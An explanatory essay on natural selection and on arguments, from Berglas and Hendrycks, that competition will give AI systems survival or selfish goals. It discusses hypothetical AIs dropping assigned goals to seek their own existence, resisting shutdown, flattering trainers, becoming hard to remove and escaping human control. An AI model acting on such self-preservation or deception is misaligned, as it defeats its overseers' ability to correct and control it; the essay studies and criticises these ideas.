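# Natural selection, research funding and the goals of AI systems

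## What natural selection needs, and how it is related to goals

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings without a designer, and biologists have since applied the same reasoning to viruses, molecules and the cells of the body. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to AI systems. Developers copy these systems, alter them and drop the ones that do badly, while companies compete for customers and laboratories compete for money. If that amounts to natural selection, AI systems might come to resemble living things in other ways, especially in a tendency to preserve themselves. This idea involves two separate claims, that selection happens among AI systems and that selection, where it happens,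 gives its products particular goals.

### Variation, heredity and differences in fitness

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation). These differences must affect fitness, which is the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves relative to its rivals. Descendants must tend to resemble what they came from (heredity). When a trait meets all three conditions, its share of the population will usually change. Exceptions include balanced cases, such as two types that each do well only while rare.

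Lewontin's own wording of the heredity condition was stricter, since it required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that heritable traits are enough. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to fitness from then on. Lewontin's later versions of the condition also require only heritable traits.

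The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's simple example of wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so raise more cubs, which inherit the long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. This change would stop if all the wolves had legs of the same length, or if the prey were so slow that any wolf could catch it. It would also stop if cubs got their leg length at random, because each generation would lose what the last had gained.

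Software can meet the same conditions. Avida, a program for studying evolution inside a computer, holds a population of small programs, each a string of instructions. According to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, a program copies itself one instruction at a time into a new region of memory, and occasionally a random wrong instruction ends up in the copy. These errors supply the variation, and the copying supplies the heredity. Memory and processor time are limited, so the programs differ in how many copies they leave, and the fastest replicator under the prevailing conditions comes to dominate, according to *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*.

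The list leaves out several things that people associate with natural selection. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one of them divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation can be non-random, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. The theory therefore still applies when an engineer changes a design on purpose, but the engineer's foresight explains part of the result.

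Reproduction is harder to do without. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type more often than another while none of them reproduce. The proportions of the two types change, but he counts this culling as only a part of natural selection. If half of all AI start-ups closed in a year, that would also be only culling until somebody copied the survivors.

### The Price equation

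How far a trait spreads in one round depends on how strongly it goes with fitness and on how faithfully the copies preserve it. In 1970 the theorist George Price derived an equation that separates these two influences. In words, the change in the average value of a trait is the part due to selection plus the part due to offspring differing from their parents. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

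W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait value of member i of the population and wᵢ is its number of offspring. W is the average number of offspring, and ΔZ is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next. Δzᵢ is the difference between the average trait value of member i's offspring and its own. E is the average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the two do not vary together.

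Suppose there are 100 AI projects and half of them have some trait, such as a habit of staging impressive demonstrations. A project scores 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it does not, so the average score is the trait's share, 0.50. Projects with the trait leave 1.2 copies each on average and the rest leave 0.8. The next round therefore has 50 × 1.2 = 60 projects with the trait and 50 × 0.8 = 40 without it. The equation gives the same answer. W, the average number of copies, is 1. The covariance of w and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.10. The copies are faithful, so the other term is zero and the share rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

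If a tenth of the copies lose the trait, perhaps because a new manager dislikes demonstrations, 54 of the 60 still have it. The selection term is still 0.10, but the transmission term is −0.06 (half the population, times 1.2 copies each, times a loss of 0.1). The share therefore rises by only 0.04, to 0.54.

The gap widens over more rounds. With faithful copying, the ratio of projects with the trait to projects without it grows by half each round, and after ten rounds about 98 per cent have it. If a tenth of the copies lose the trait each round, its share levels off at 70 per cent, where the losses cancel the gains. If a third lost it, the trait would die out, even though projects with it leave 50 per cent more copies than projects without it. Anyone who argues that selection will spread a trait through AI systems therefore needs to show how reliably the trait survives copying, as well as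 what advantage it brings.

The equation is bookkeeping, and it covers much more than living things. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, applies it to a shopper who picks the best of three apples, with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Average quality goes from 0.5 on the shelf to 0.9 in the basket, and all of that is selection. If the shopper's rough handling takes 0.05 off every apple, the damage appears in the other term and the total change is 0.35. No apple has reproduced. That a process fits the Price equation is thus weak evidence that it will behave like biological evolution. (With fitness itself in the place of the trait, the equation yields Fisher's theorem, a result about when average fitness must rise.)

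### Chance, choice and accumulation

A trait can also become common by luck, which biologists call random drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls. Colour has no effect on a blindfolded draw, but the proportions of colours in a small handful will often differ from those in the urn. If you draw ten balls from a large urn that is half red, about one time in three the split between red and non-red will be 7 to 3 or more uneven. In a draw of a thousand, a split that lopsided practically never happens. On the account that the encyclopedia traces to the philosopher Roberta Millstein and others, selection occurs when heritable differences are a cause of differences in reproduction, and drift occurs when they are causally irrelevant.

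It is hard to tell selection from drift by the outcome alone. Biologists have argued since the 1950s over whether the colours and bands of one species of land snail reflect selection or drift. In the example of the 100 projects, if the trait had no effect and each new project copied an old one at random, the trait's share would still reach 0.60 or more about once in 35 rounds. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, and in a population that small, a feature may become universal because the company that happened to have it did well for other reasons.

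Artificial selection is selection in which people choose which variants get copied, as a pigeon breeder does. Darwin leaned heavily on the comparison with breeders, and Godfrey-Smith treats the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant within biology, where preference and choice play a part in many cases that everyone calls natural. A peahen choosing a mate is one. With AI the line has more practical weight, because a human chooser can change the criterion or stop. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines systems that design their own successors and still leaves people to allocate the computing resources, and with them the power to decide which lineages grow. (A lineage is a chain of designs, each derived from the one before.)

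In most of these examples, selection only changes the proportions of variants that already exist. Eyes and wings require cumulative selection, in which the survivors of one round of sorting reproduce with new variations and the next round starts from there. The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in Spiral Nature, contrasts this with waves sorting pebbles on a beach by size, which is not random but happens once and builds nothing. The steps in cumulative selection are mostly small. Sterelny illustrates why in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* with a horse born with a horn, which would be a burden without a stronger skull and neck to carry the weight.

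Cumulative selection also works in software. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues let populations of self-copying programs mutate and compete. The programs often evolved complex logic functions that needed many instructions working together, but only by building on simpler functions that had evolved earlier and also brought an advantage. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, and no particular intermediate step was essential. Selection would probably also need many rounds, with some advantage along the way, to build an elaborate disposition in an AI system from nothing, such as a habit of scheming to avoid replacement.

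### Selection for a trait, and having it as a goal

Natural selection can act on things that have no goals. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules multiply in a test tube with a copying enzyme and a supply of chemical building blocks. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, though both doubled every minute without it. At the slower rates, the mutant would increase more than a thousandfold relative to the ordinary type in 41 minutes. It would do so without trying to, because it had a shape that happened to copy well in that mixture.

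Animals have goals, in the sense of outcomes that they work towards by different routes as circumstances change, but leaving as many descendants as possible is hardly ever one of them. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness in the past. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, so people who liked them ate better and left more children, and the liking spread. People still have the same tastes now that chocolate is cheap. They eat cookies because they like them, whereas a person whose deliberate aim was to spread their genes would, Yudkowsky writes, never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

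His argument depends on the difference between what caused a trait and what effect the trait has now. A designer makes a screwdriver to turn screws, but that purpose exists only in the designer's head, and the screwdriver will not change shape when someone uses it on the wrong screw. Taste buds exist because a long series of ancestors liked sugar and had children. That history determined what taste buds do, but it cannot change them now that liking sugar has different consequences.

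Selection also rarely produces the direct goal because simple drives came earlier and worked well enough. If one ancestor eats fruit for its sweetness and another eats it because he has worked out that calories will mean more grandchildren, but they eat the same fruit and raise the same number of children, selection has no difference to act on. The second ancestor also has to understand heredity, which nobody did at the time, and reason it through at every meal. Simple drives can still produce flexible behaviour. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example that evolution supplied its author's hunger, but he worked out for himself that there was Swiss cheese in the fridge.

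Contraception shows the gap most clearly. For most of human history, sexual desire led to children because people had no reliable way to prevent pregnancy. Now that they have one, many people still feel the desire but have only two children, or none. Similarly, parental love attaches people strongly to the children they have, including adopted children who carry none of their genes, but it does not make most people want as many children as possible.

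Humans have nevertheless kept some of what selection gave them. If success is measured by the lasting existence of humanity, or of whatever people value in it, rather than by the number of gene copies, humans look rather successful. There are more than eight billion of them, they live in almost every climate, and they may one day settle other planets, or they may destroy themselves. Drives that developed in small bands of foragers still help people survive in conditions that no forager ever met.

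This defence relies on a measure of success chosen after the fact. The record so far is equally consistent with selection for copies of DNA, for copies in any material, or for persistence of any kind. These could be told apart only in futures where, for example, people replace their DNA with something else. The defence does show that a drive can keep serving survival long after the surroundings have changed, but it doesn't show that anyone has the survival of their lineage as a goal.

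Natural selection is still acting on humans. Where contraception is easy to get, a person's wish to have children affects how many they have much more directly than it used to. If that wish is partly heritable, it should slowly become more common. So selection can in principle bring a goal closer to reproduction itself, given enough generations and an environment where the direct goal does better than its stand-ins. Selection on AI systems could similarly produce a survival drive, meaning a disposition to keep oneself running or copied regardless of the current task. But outlasting its rivals is poor evidence that an AI system has such a drive, since it may simply have been cheaper.

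### Parameters, released models and research programmes

Lewontin applied his conditions to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations, and noted that selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In a mutant strain of the mould *Aspergillus*, for example, abnormal particles multiply faster than normal ones inside the cell, but a mould left with only abnormal particles dies. Claims about selection in AI also concern different levels and are easy to confuse. They may be about the parameters inside a model during training, the models and prompts that people use after release, or the research programmes that compete for money.

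Most current AI models are neural networks, which are formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by gradient descent. A training program runs the model on examples and measures its error as a single number, the loss. For every parameter, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply (the gradient). It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a single parameter θ has a loss of (θ − 3)², the slope at θ = 5 is 4. A step of a tenth of the slope moves θ to 4.6 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56. Further steps bring θ closer to 3. The common form, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

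Gradient descent and natural selection share a mathematical form. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the Price equation to derive a general rule for change, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is a force towards improvement, M is a metric that rescales the force, b is a bias such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Natural selection and stochastic gradient descent are both special cases. But the rule does not specify what counts as improvement. An ordinary training run adjusts one set of parameters in place, with no rival copies, and a change persists because it lowers the loss, regardless of how it affects the number of copies that people later make. Training can leave a model with dispositions that go wrong in new surroundings, as the human taste for sugar has, but it does not follow that these would be dispositions to survive.

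Released models and prompts come closer to Lewontin's conditions. People copy a model's weights, adjust them and pass on the result. Users also share prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, and change them along the way. Fitness here means how many copies are in use and how many later designs derive from them. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* predicts that people will copy models that seem useful more than others. A model could therefore gain copies by impressing users as well as by serving them. Selection at different levels can also conflict. For example, a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions may spread quickly among users while driving customers away from the company behind the model.

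A research programme is a line of work with its own methods, people and questions. It leaves descendants when a funder renews it, when its students set up groups of their own, or when rivals imitate it. Heredity is loose at this level, since each new group changes what it takes over. There are also far fewer programmes than copies of a popular model. A programme mainly passes on its way of doing research. Competition for money acts less directly on the goals of the AI systems that a programme builds, and could shape those goals only to the extent that they affect who gets funded.

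## The argument that competition for funding makes survival the goal of every AI

One attempt to get from competition for money to a survival drive is a post by Anthony Berglas, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, which appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in about 2014. His book *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* (2015) followed soon afterwards and also tries to predict how natural selection would shape an intelligent machine. Readers disliked the post (by one count 19 voted against it and 6 for it), but many of them explained why, and Berglas answered. His argument runs as follows:

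1. AI applications are expensive to build, and there are always more possible applications than anyone can fund properly.
2. Applications that attract money grow, and their growth helps them attract more. Developers abandon the others or let them fade. Usefulness is only one of the things that attract money.
3. An application that did badly at its stated goal would lose its support and disappear. The stated goal is therefore a means to existing.
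4. Once people no longer control AI systems, an AI that drops its assigned goal and works only on existing can grow faster than AIs that keep theirs, and it will displace them.
5. In the long run, then, every AI will have existence as its one final goal.

Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine* that the researcher Dan Hendrycks has since argued, along similar lines, that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Hardly anyone disputes that AI projects compete for money, but people disagree about how this competition affects the systems' goals.

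### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent seeks for its own sake). The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis formally. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis written mainly for philosophers, uses it to argue against the hope that a sufficiently clever AI would work out the right morality and act on it. The standard counterexample is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which might understand human morality perfectly well but take no interest in it.

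The defence uses the example of an idealised agent that predicts the outcome of each action, scores the outcomes and takes the action with the best expected score. The scoring rule could count paperclips, happy people or digits of pi, and the rest of the agent would work the same way.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Orthogonality Thesis* says that it requires at least one possible agent for each combination of intelligence and goal, but does not require every design to suit every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical AI design, can care only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rebuild to care about making diamonds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* likewise points out that the usual arguments show only that the combinations are possible, not how likely people are to build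 them.

The title of Berglas's post is therefore an overstatement. Even if a thousand years of competition would leave only AIs that care about existing, a brilliant AI devoted to paperclips would still be possible, just as a flightless bird is possible on an island full of cats, though it may not last. Berglas more or less granted this in the comments, where he called the thesis "obviously sound for an instant" and said the key issue was whether goals stay stable.

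### Survival as a means and survival as the end

Other writers had already argued that AIs would try to survive, but for a different reason. Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, pointed out that some things help with almost any final goal. Berglas lists them as self-preservation, better thinking, creativity, more resources and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping the same final goal while one's mind changes. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. For example, a chess-playing AI would try to stay switched on because it can't win a game while it is off.

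Berglas argues that the chess computer Deep Blue played chess in order to exist, since its developers would have given up and switched it off if it had played badly. In his view, survival is the "super goal", and playing chess is one way to achieve it.

The two accounts often predict the same behaviour, but they differ when survival and the assigned goal conflict. One commenter imagined a paperclip AI that has turned everything within reach into paperclips except its own hardware. The AI should convert its hardware too if survival was only a means to making paperclips, but should stop if survival was its real goal. Similarly, by Omohundro's reasoning, an AI designed to do one job and then shut down has a reason to keep running only until the job is finished. The accounts also differ over value drift, the unplanned change of a system's goals as it is modified or copied. Omohundro and Bostrom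 expect a capable AI to protect its final goal, whereas Berglas expects it to lose that goal gradually.

### What competition for funding can select

Berglas compares present-day software to domestic animals, which live and breed if they have the properties their owners want, such as speed in horses and fatness in pigs. But a pig is fat because farmers bred from fat pigs, and it does not follow that the pig wants to be fat or eats in order to have descendants.

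He applies the same reasoning to things that have no goals in the ordinary sense. An apple tree makes juicy apples because people look after trees that do, and a toaster that fails to toast gets thrown away. He adds that this requires no conscious choice. "Goal" then means only the effect that explains why the thing still exists, which gives no reason to expect it to resist being switched off. When a commenter asked whether a rock has the goal of existing, the reply was that a rock is passive, whereas a worm produces offspring that resemble it. A toaster doesn't produce offspring either, so by that test it has no goal.

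Another commenter objected that Deep Blue had no goal of existing in the usual sense of "goal". It chose chess moves, and nothing in it represented its own funding. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Pagel (2015) held more generally that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. That may have been true of computers at the time, but Berglas's claim is mainly about what competition would do to later ones.

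The most careful comment in the thread separated these two claims. Berglas's premises imply at most that artificial agents would converge on survival values if natural selection had plenty of time to act and nothing else interfered, not that every agent has such a goal now. Until then, other influences dominate, including artificial selection by people, who already choose assistants that seem friendly.

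While people hold the money, the argument implies that AI systems will have whatever traits attract it. One of these could be a readiness to shut down without fuss. Berglas links funding to survival by arguing that smarter programs will probably start to care more directly about whether they survive, and so will help persuade people to give them more resources. That could happen, but software can also win funding by working well or performing well in a demonstration, and a customer who noticed a product lobbying to be kept running would have a reason to cancel it. To reach his conclusion, Berglas also needs people to lose control, and that step of the argument is no stronger or weaker because AI projects compete for money.

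### The paperclip race

Berglas argues for this further step with a thought experiment. Several superintelligent AIs make paperclips. Through a random event or a programming error, one of them loses that goal and reverts to the goal of existing. Because it no longer spends resources on making useless paperclips, it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. He compares an assigned goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilful person may keep the pencil upright for a long time, but eventually some small disturbance knocks it over, and it never gets up by itself.

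The speed of the takeover depends on how much the paperclips cost. Suppose that the deviant AI starts with one thousandth of all computing resources and grows by 10 per cent a period, while its rivals grow by 9 per cent. The ratio of its resources to theirs starts at 1 to 999, and each period multiplies it by 1.10/1.09, or about 1.009. The deviant has half the total when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

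n = ln(999) / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 760 periods

if nobody interferes. For about the first 250 of these periods it has less than one per cent of the total. The rivals meanwhile would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁸, which no supply of hardware could support. Long before the end, the contest would turn into a struggle over a fixed stock of machines, and an AI's skill at taking or defending hardware might matter more than its savings on paperclips.

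Several commenters objected that natural selection needs many iterations. One wrote that an AI that had crossed the universe to reach us would presumably have been through some selection, but a newly built AI has been through none and may do almost anything. Another replied that an AI could evolve much faster than anything that depends on DNA if it scattered slightly varied copies of itself or tested variations in simulation. The calculation above supports both points, since the takeover needs more than seven centuries if a period is a year, but about a month if it is an hour. Berglas expects AIs to improve themselves over hours, but he gives no evidence for this.

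He also assumes that the paperclip AIs make paperclips while they grow. An AI that wanted as many as possible in the long run could put all its resources into growth and make the paperclips later. With growth of 10 per cent a period, waiting one period turns one potential paperclip into 1.1. The AI will therefore wait if it values a paperclip next period at more than about 91 per cent of a paperclip now. An AI that waits grows at the full 10 per cent, so the deviant no longer has an advantage over it.

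A commenter made the same point without the numbers. A paperclip AI will choose whatever leads to the most paperclips, including survival and growth, and it loses the competition only if it is too impatient. An AI that seeks power for its own sake could be more impatient. For example, it might value a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as highly as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow, while the paperclip AI would wait a century to double its output.

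This reply implies that if competition never ends, a patient paperclip AI may never make paperclips. It would spend all its time on survival and growth, and people living alongside it could not distinguish it from an AI that cared about nothing else. So Berglas could be right about how such AIs would behave even if he is wrong about their final goals.

There is also a difficulty with the word "reverted". If an AI sought survival only to make paperclips, an error that removed its interest in paperclips would also remove its reason to survive, and it might do nothing. To produce Berglas's deviant, the error must also install survival as a new final goal, and such errors are presumably rarer than errors that just break something. Selection cannot favour a survival goal until one has appeared, and the single deviant could crash or be deleted before it spread.

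### Whether an AI could keep its goal

The most common objection in the thread was that a capable AI would spend resources on protecting its goals. It would also destroy AIs with competing goals early on, because that leads to more paperclips in the end. One commenter suggested that it could keep its source code on several drives and have the hardware synchronise them. Unlike a tilting pencil, an AI that checks itself against a stored copy might notice that its goals are drifting. In the worked case, it would have about 250 periods to deal with a rival that had less than one per cent of the resources. A commenter who discussed head starts thought that even a few days might be enough.

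Berglas's defenders replied that an AI that has to prevent every kind of drift will grow more slowly than a rival that lets its values change. One commenter thought it almost self-evident that AIs with value drift would have the advantage, since they could make many copies with slightly different values and the fitter copies would spread. However, it matters a great deal how much protection slows growth. If it lowered growth only from 10 to 9.9 per cent, the deviant would need about 7,600 periods to reach half the total, and it would have to escape notice for even longer than before.

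A more serious difficulty is that an AI may want to keep its goal but be unable to. When an AI improves itself, the less capable earlier version has to predict what the more complex later version will want. A fixed component that scores outcomes might stay unchanged while cleverer components around it took control of the system. Commenters also raised the "Cartesianism problem", in which an agent treats itself as separate from the world it acts on. Such an AI might damage its own hardware, or fight a copy of itself after an accident had split its mind into parts. Others replied that humans have the same weakness in theory but mostly manage not to harm themselves.

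An objector argued that an AI's values would drift until they happened to include a guard against further drift, and would then stop changing. The reply on Berglas's side was that they would drift until the AI's goal was its own existence, and natural selection would then keep that goal in place. Either outcome seems possible. A paperclip goal that is well guarded against drift can last as long as no rival without such a guard grows large enough to threaten it. A survival goal can last because any departure from it puts an AI at a disadvantage. A third commenter doubted that any precise set of values could last if survival required constant adaptation.

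### A single AI, and the competition inside it

If one AI stopped all its rivals early, natural selection would have no population to act on. Berglas accepts that selection would not apply to a single AI without competition, but he thinks this state would be unstable, because an AI that controlled the world would have to run on many computers as many somewhat independent processes. In a reply to a commenter, he wrote that these would almost certainly fragment to some extent eventually. Another commenter added that signals take longer to cross the world than to cross a room, so copies in different cities might come to resemble children more than parts of one mind.

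Berglas also expects competition inside the AI. If one part of it develops a better theorem prover, a program that finds mathematical proofs, the other parts will adopt it and stop using the old one. Over time, he concludes, the AI will consist of the components that are best at promoting themselves. He compares this to bacteria, which exchange small pieces of DNA called plasmids, so that antibiotic resistance spreads quickly even between species. In the same way, three AIs that kept exchanging their best components would gradually become one AI running on several computers, and an AI that was cut off for a while could become a new one. He gives this as one reason for doubting that AIs can be counted like people.

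The theorem prover is a weak example for his purpose. The AI selects it because it proves theorems better, which helps the AI make paperclips. This is artificial selection, with the AI as the breeder, and it would tend to preserve the paperclip goal. Components would become good at promoting themselves only if they could spread without being useful, for instance by misleading whatever part of the AI chooses between them. That may happen, just as particles in a mould can multiply while harming the mould, but a paperclip AI would have strong reason to watch for it. Fragmentation is the more plausible threat, because copies of the AI around different stars would wait years for each other's replies and could not compare their goals constantly, as copies in one building can.

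### The goals that are best for existing

Even with many AIs, drifting values and unlimited time, survival might not become the final goal. Berglas told one critic that the AIs with the goals that are best for existence will be the AIs that exist, and called this a tautology. But a goal can help an AI survive without being survival itself. Berglas conceded in the same reply that it is unclear which goals would be best for existence. He noted that killing people for their money is a poor way to raise grandchildren in human societies, and that friendliness towards other AIs might be useful.

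Commenters tested the argument against human behaviour, citing suicide, sacrifice for strangers and lifelong celibacy. Berglas thought these were good counterexamples but replied that such behaviour is rare, and that what counts is the survival of a person's genes or, for an AI, the lineage of its code. The critic answered that people understand survival in very different ways. One person lives on through children, another expects eternal life in heaven as a reward for celibacy, and a third stocks a bunker with guns and food. If "survival" covers all of these, the claim that an AI will seek survival does not help predict whether it would be friendly to humans or eliminate them.

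The human case may not apply to AI, though. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, as Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, but an advanced AI would have it from the start. Berglas relies on this difference when he writes that an AI that had helped program itself would know its own mind and do what it thought best for its survival. But understanding what helps a lineage survive is different from wanting it to survive. A biologist can understand natural selection and still not want children.

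### Intelligence as the winning goal

A more recent version of the argument replaces survival with greater intelligence as the goal that AIs end up with. The LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition would leave such goals in place. It argues that among AIs that persist and compete, those that value intelligence itself have an advantage, and that the eventual winners would care most about becoming more intelligent. It does not claim that they would be kind to humans.

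The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land. *Book review Xenosystems* describes his "Will-to-Think" as a drive to reflect on and improve oneself, including one's values. For Land, the alternative is deliberate stupidity, which would probably lose in a fight.

The 2026 post lists what a paperclip AI would have to do to keep its goal. It would need to learn enough science and strategy to win, while keeping a stable idea of what a paperclip is as its understanding of physics changed. It would have to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that didn't have these burdens. Constantly translating between physics and the human idea of a bent piece of wire takes computing power, and in a hard enough race the extra computation might make the AI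 lose.

The post does not estimate how much this would slow an AI's growth, and the argument depends on the amount. If growth fell from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent, a rival that grew at the full 10 per cent but started with a thousandth of the resources would need about 76,000 periods to catch up. A paperclip AI could also value intelligence purely as a means to making paperclips. The post answers that competition tests both whether an AI pursues the right means on one occasion and whether its motives hold up under reflection and surprise. This is a reason to doubt that a fixed goal would always last, but it does not show that intelligence would replace it as the goal.

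Jessica Taylor, another critic of orthogonality, gives a more concrete example in a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. It comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Developers who want an agent to beat the game Minecraft could reward it only for winning, but in practice this fails. An agent rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to win, even though those rewards do not match the real aim. Rewarding the means can therefore work better than rewarding the end. However, this is a problem of learning, because an unskilled agent almost never wins and so gets almost no rewards to learn from. An AI that could already plan would depend less on rewards along the way.

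Commenters on the 2026 post questioned whether intelligence would win. One pointed to ants, which are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Small programs that replicated using very few resources, mutated quickly and copied useful mechanisms from one another might defeat very clever agents by being fast, numerous and varied. The reply was that ants do not compete with humans for control, and that if they did, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Others noted that thinking uses energy, so where the supply is fixed, the most competitive design may not be the most intelligent. Defenders answered that intelligence has also found new supplies of energy, with humans as the main example. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much energy is left to find.

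Another commenter argued that an AI would not necessarily abandon a goal after learning that training had produced it by accident. People know that evolution made them love their children, and they still love them. Learning where a value came from is a reason to give it up only if it conflicts with another value one already has.

The post says the strongest objection is lock-in, the possibility that an AI with a foolish goal might get far enough ahead to stop all competition. It answers that such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. But an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could do all this in order to make more paperclips. The post also lists results that would count against its view. One is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand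 the world. Another is that, in complex environments, agents with narrow, rigid goals routinely beat agents built to increase their own intelligence.

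## Whether AI development meets the conditions for natural selection

In Berglas's account, natural selection takes over only after people lose control of AI. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection starts earlier, while companies and armed forces are still choosing which AIs to use, and that it helps cause the loss of control. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He expects selfish AIs to outcompete any unselfish ones that developers build. His argument is also a reply to optimists who, as Boudry and Friederich report, think that machines, having never evolved, will not seek power.

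### The three conditions, applied to AI

Hendrycks expects many different AIs because users want different things. Companies want profit, armies want defence, and individuals will adapt a general model to their own needs. Variety is also useful because several AI systems that pool their answers are usually more accurate than one, and a mixed population is less likely to fail all at once.

He calls heredity "retention" and requires only that each version resemble the last, not that anything reproduce. This can happen when a developer copies and modifies a model, an AI imitates an earlier one, or AIs design their own successors. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Godfrey-Smith is stricter about reproduction, but the difference matters little here because developers do copy what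 succeeds.

Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how widely an AI spreads, and he illustrates it with web browsers. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer became slow and worked badly with newer websites. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

AIs could spread by being accurate or cheap, but also by only seeming useful. People who train a model reward answers they believe are true, so a model can do well by telling them what they expect to hear. An AI can also last longer by being hard to remove. One that is part of a company's daily operations is more likely to be running years later than one that is easy to switch off.

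Competition strengthens these effects by putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company then saves money by just telling the AI to run another campaign, and its rivals have to do the same. Later the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some companies also relax their AIs' rules from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with the looser rule has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law undetected is profitable.

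In his military example, commanders believe that giving their AIs more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. If the AIs would otherwise win the war, giving them more autonomy minimises the expected harm unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as defeat. Commanders who think defeat would end their country may well take that risk, even if the rest of humanity would not.

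Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from programs such as Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that perform better but are hard to understand. But he acknowledges that deaths in American commercial flying fell by 95 per cent over 20 years. Boudry and Friederich attribute this improvement partly to competition, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

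They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because a general-purpose system can fail in many more ways. But the comparison shows that strong competition can favour safe designs when customers and regulators punish unsafe ones.

### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would spread less, even though lions don't know about genes. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed can count as selfish in the same sense, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

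An AI that helps other AIs but not humans also counts as selfish if the AIs carry similar information. Hendrycks compares it to a bee that dies defending relatives in its hive. He points out that selfishness therefore does not always imply self-preservation or power-seeking. An AI might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for its copies.

This broad definition makes the second premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. A spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work would arguably meet the definition. Yet Hendrycks also writes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". Behaviour that helps a design spread does not establish this claim about their motives, because AIs can also spread by cooperating with the people who decide what to copy.

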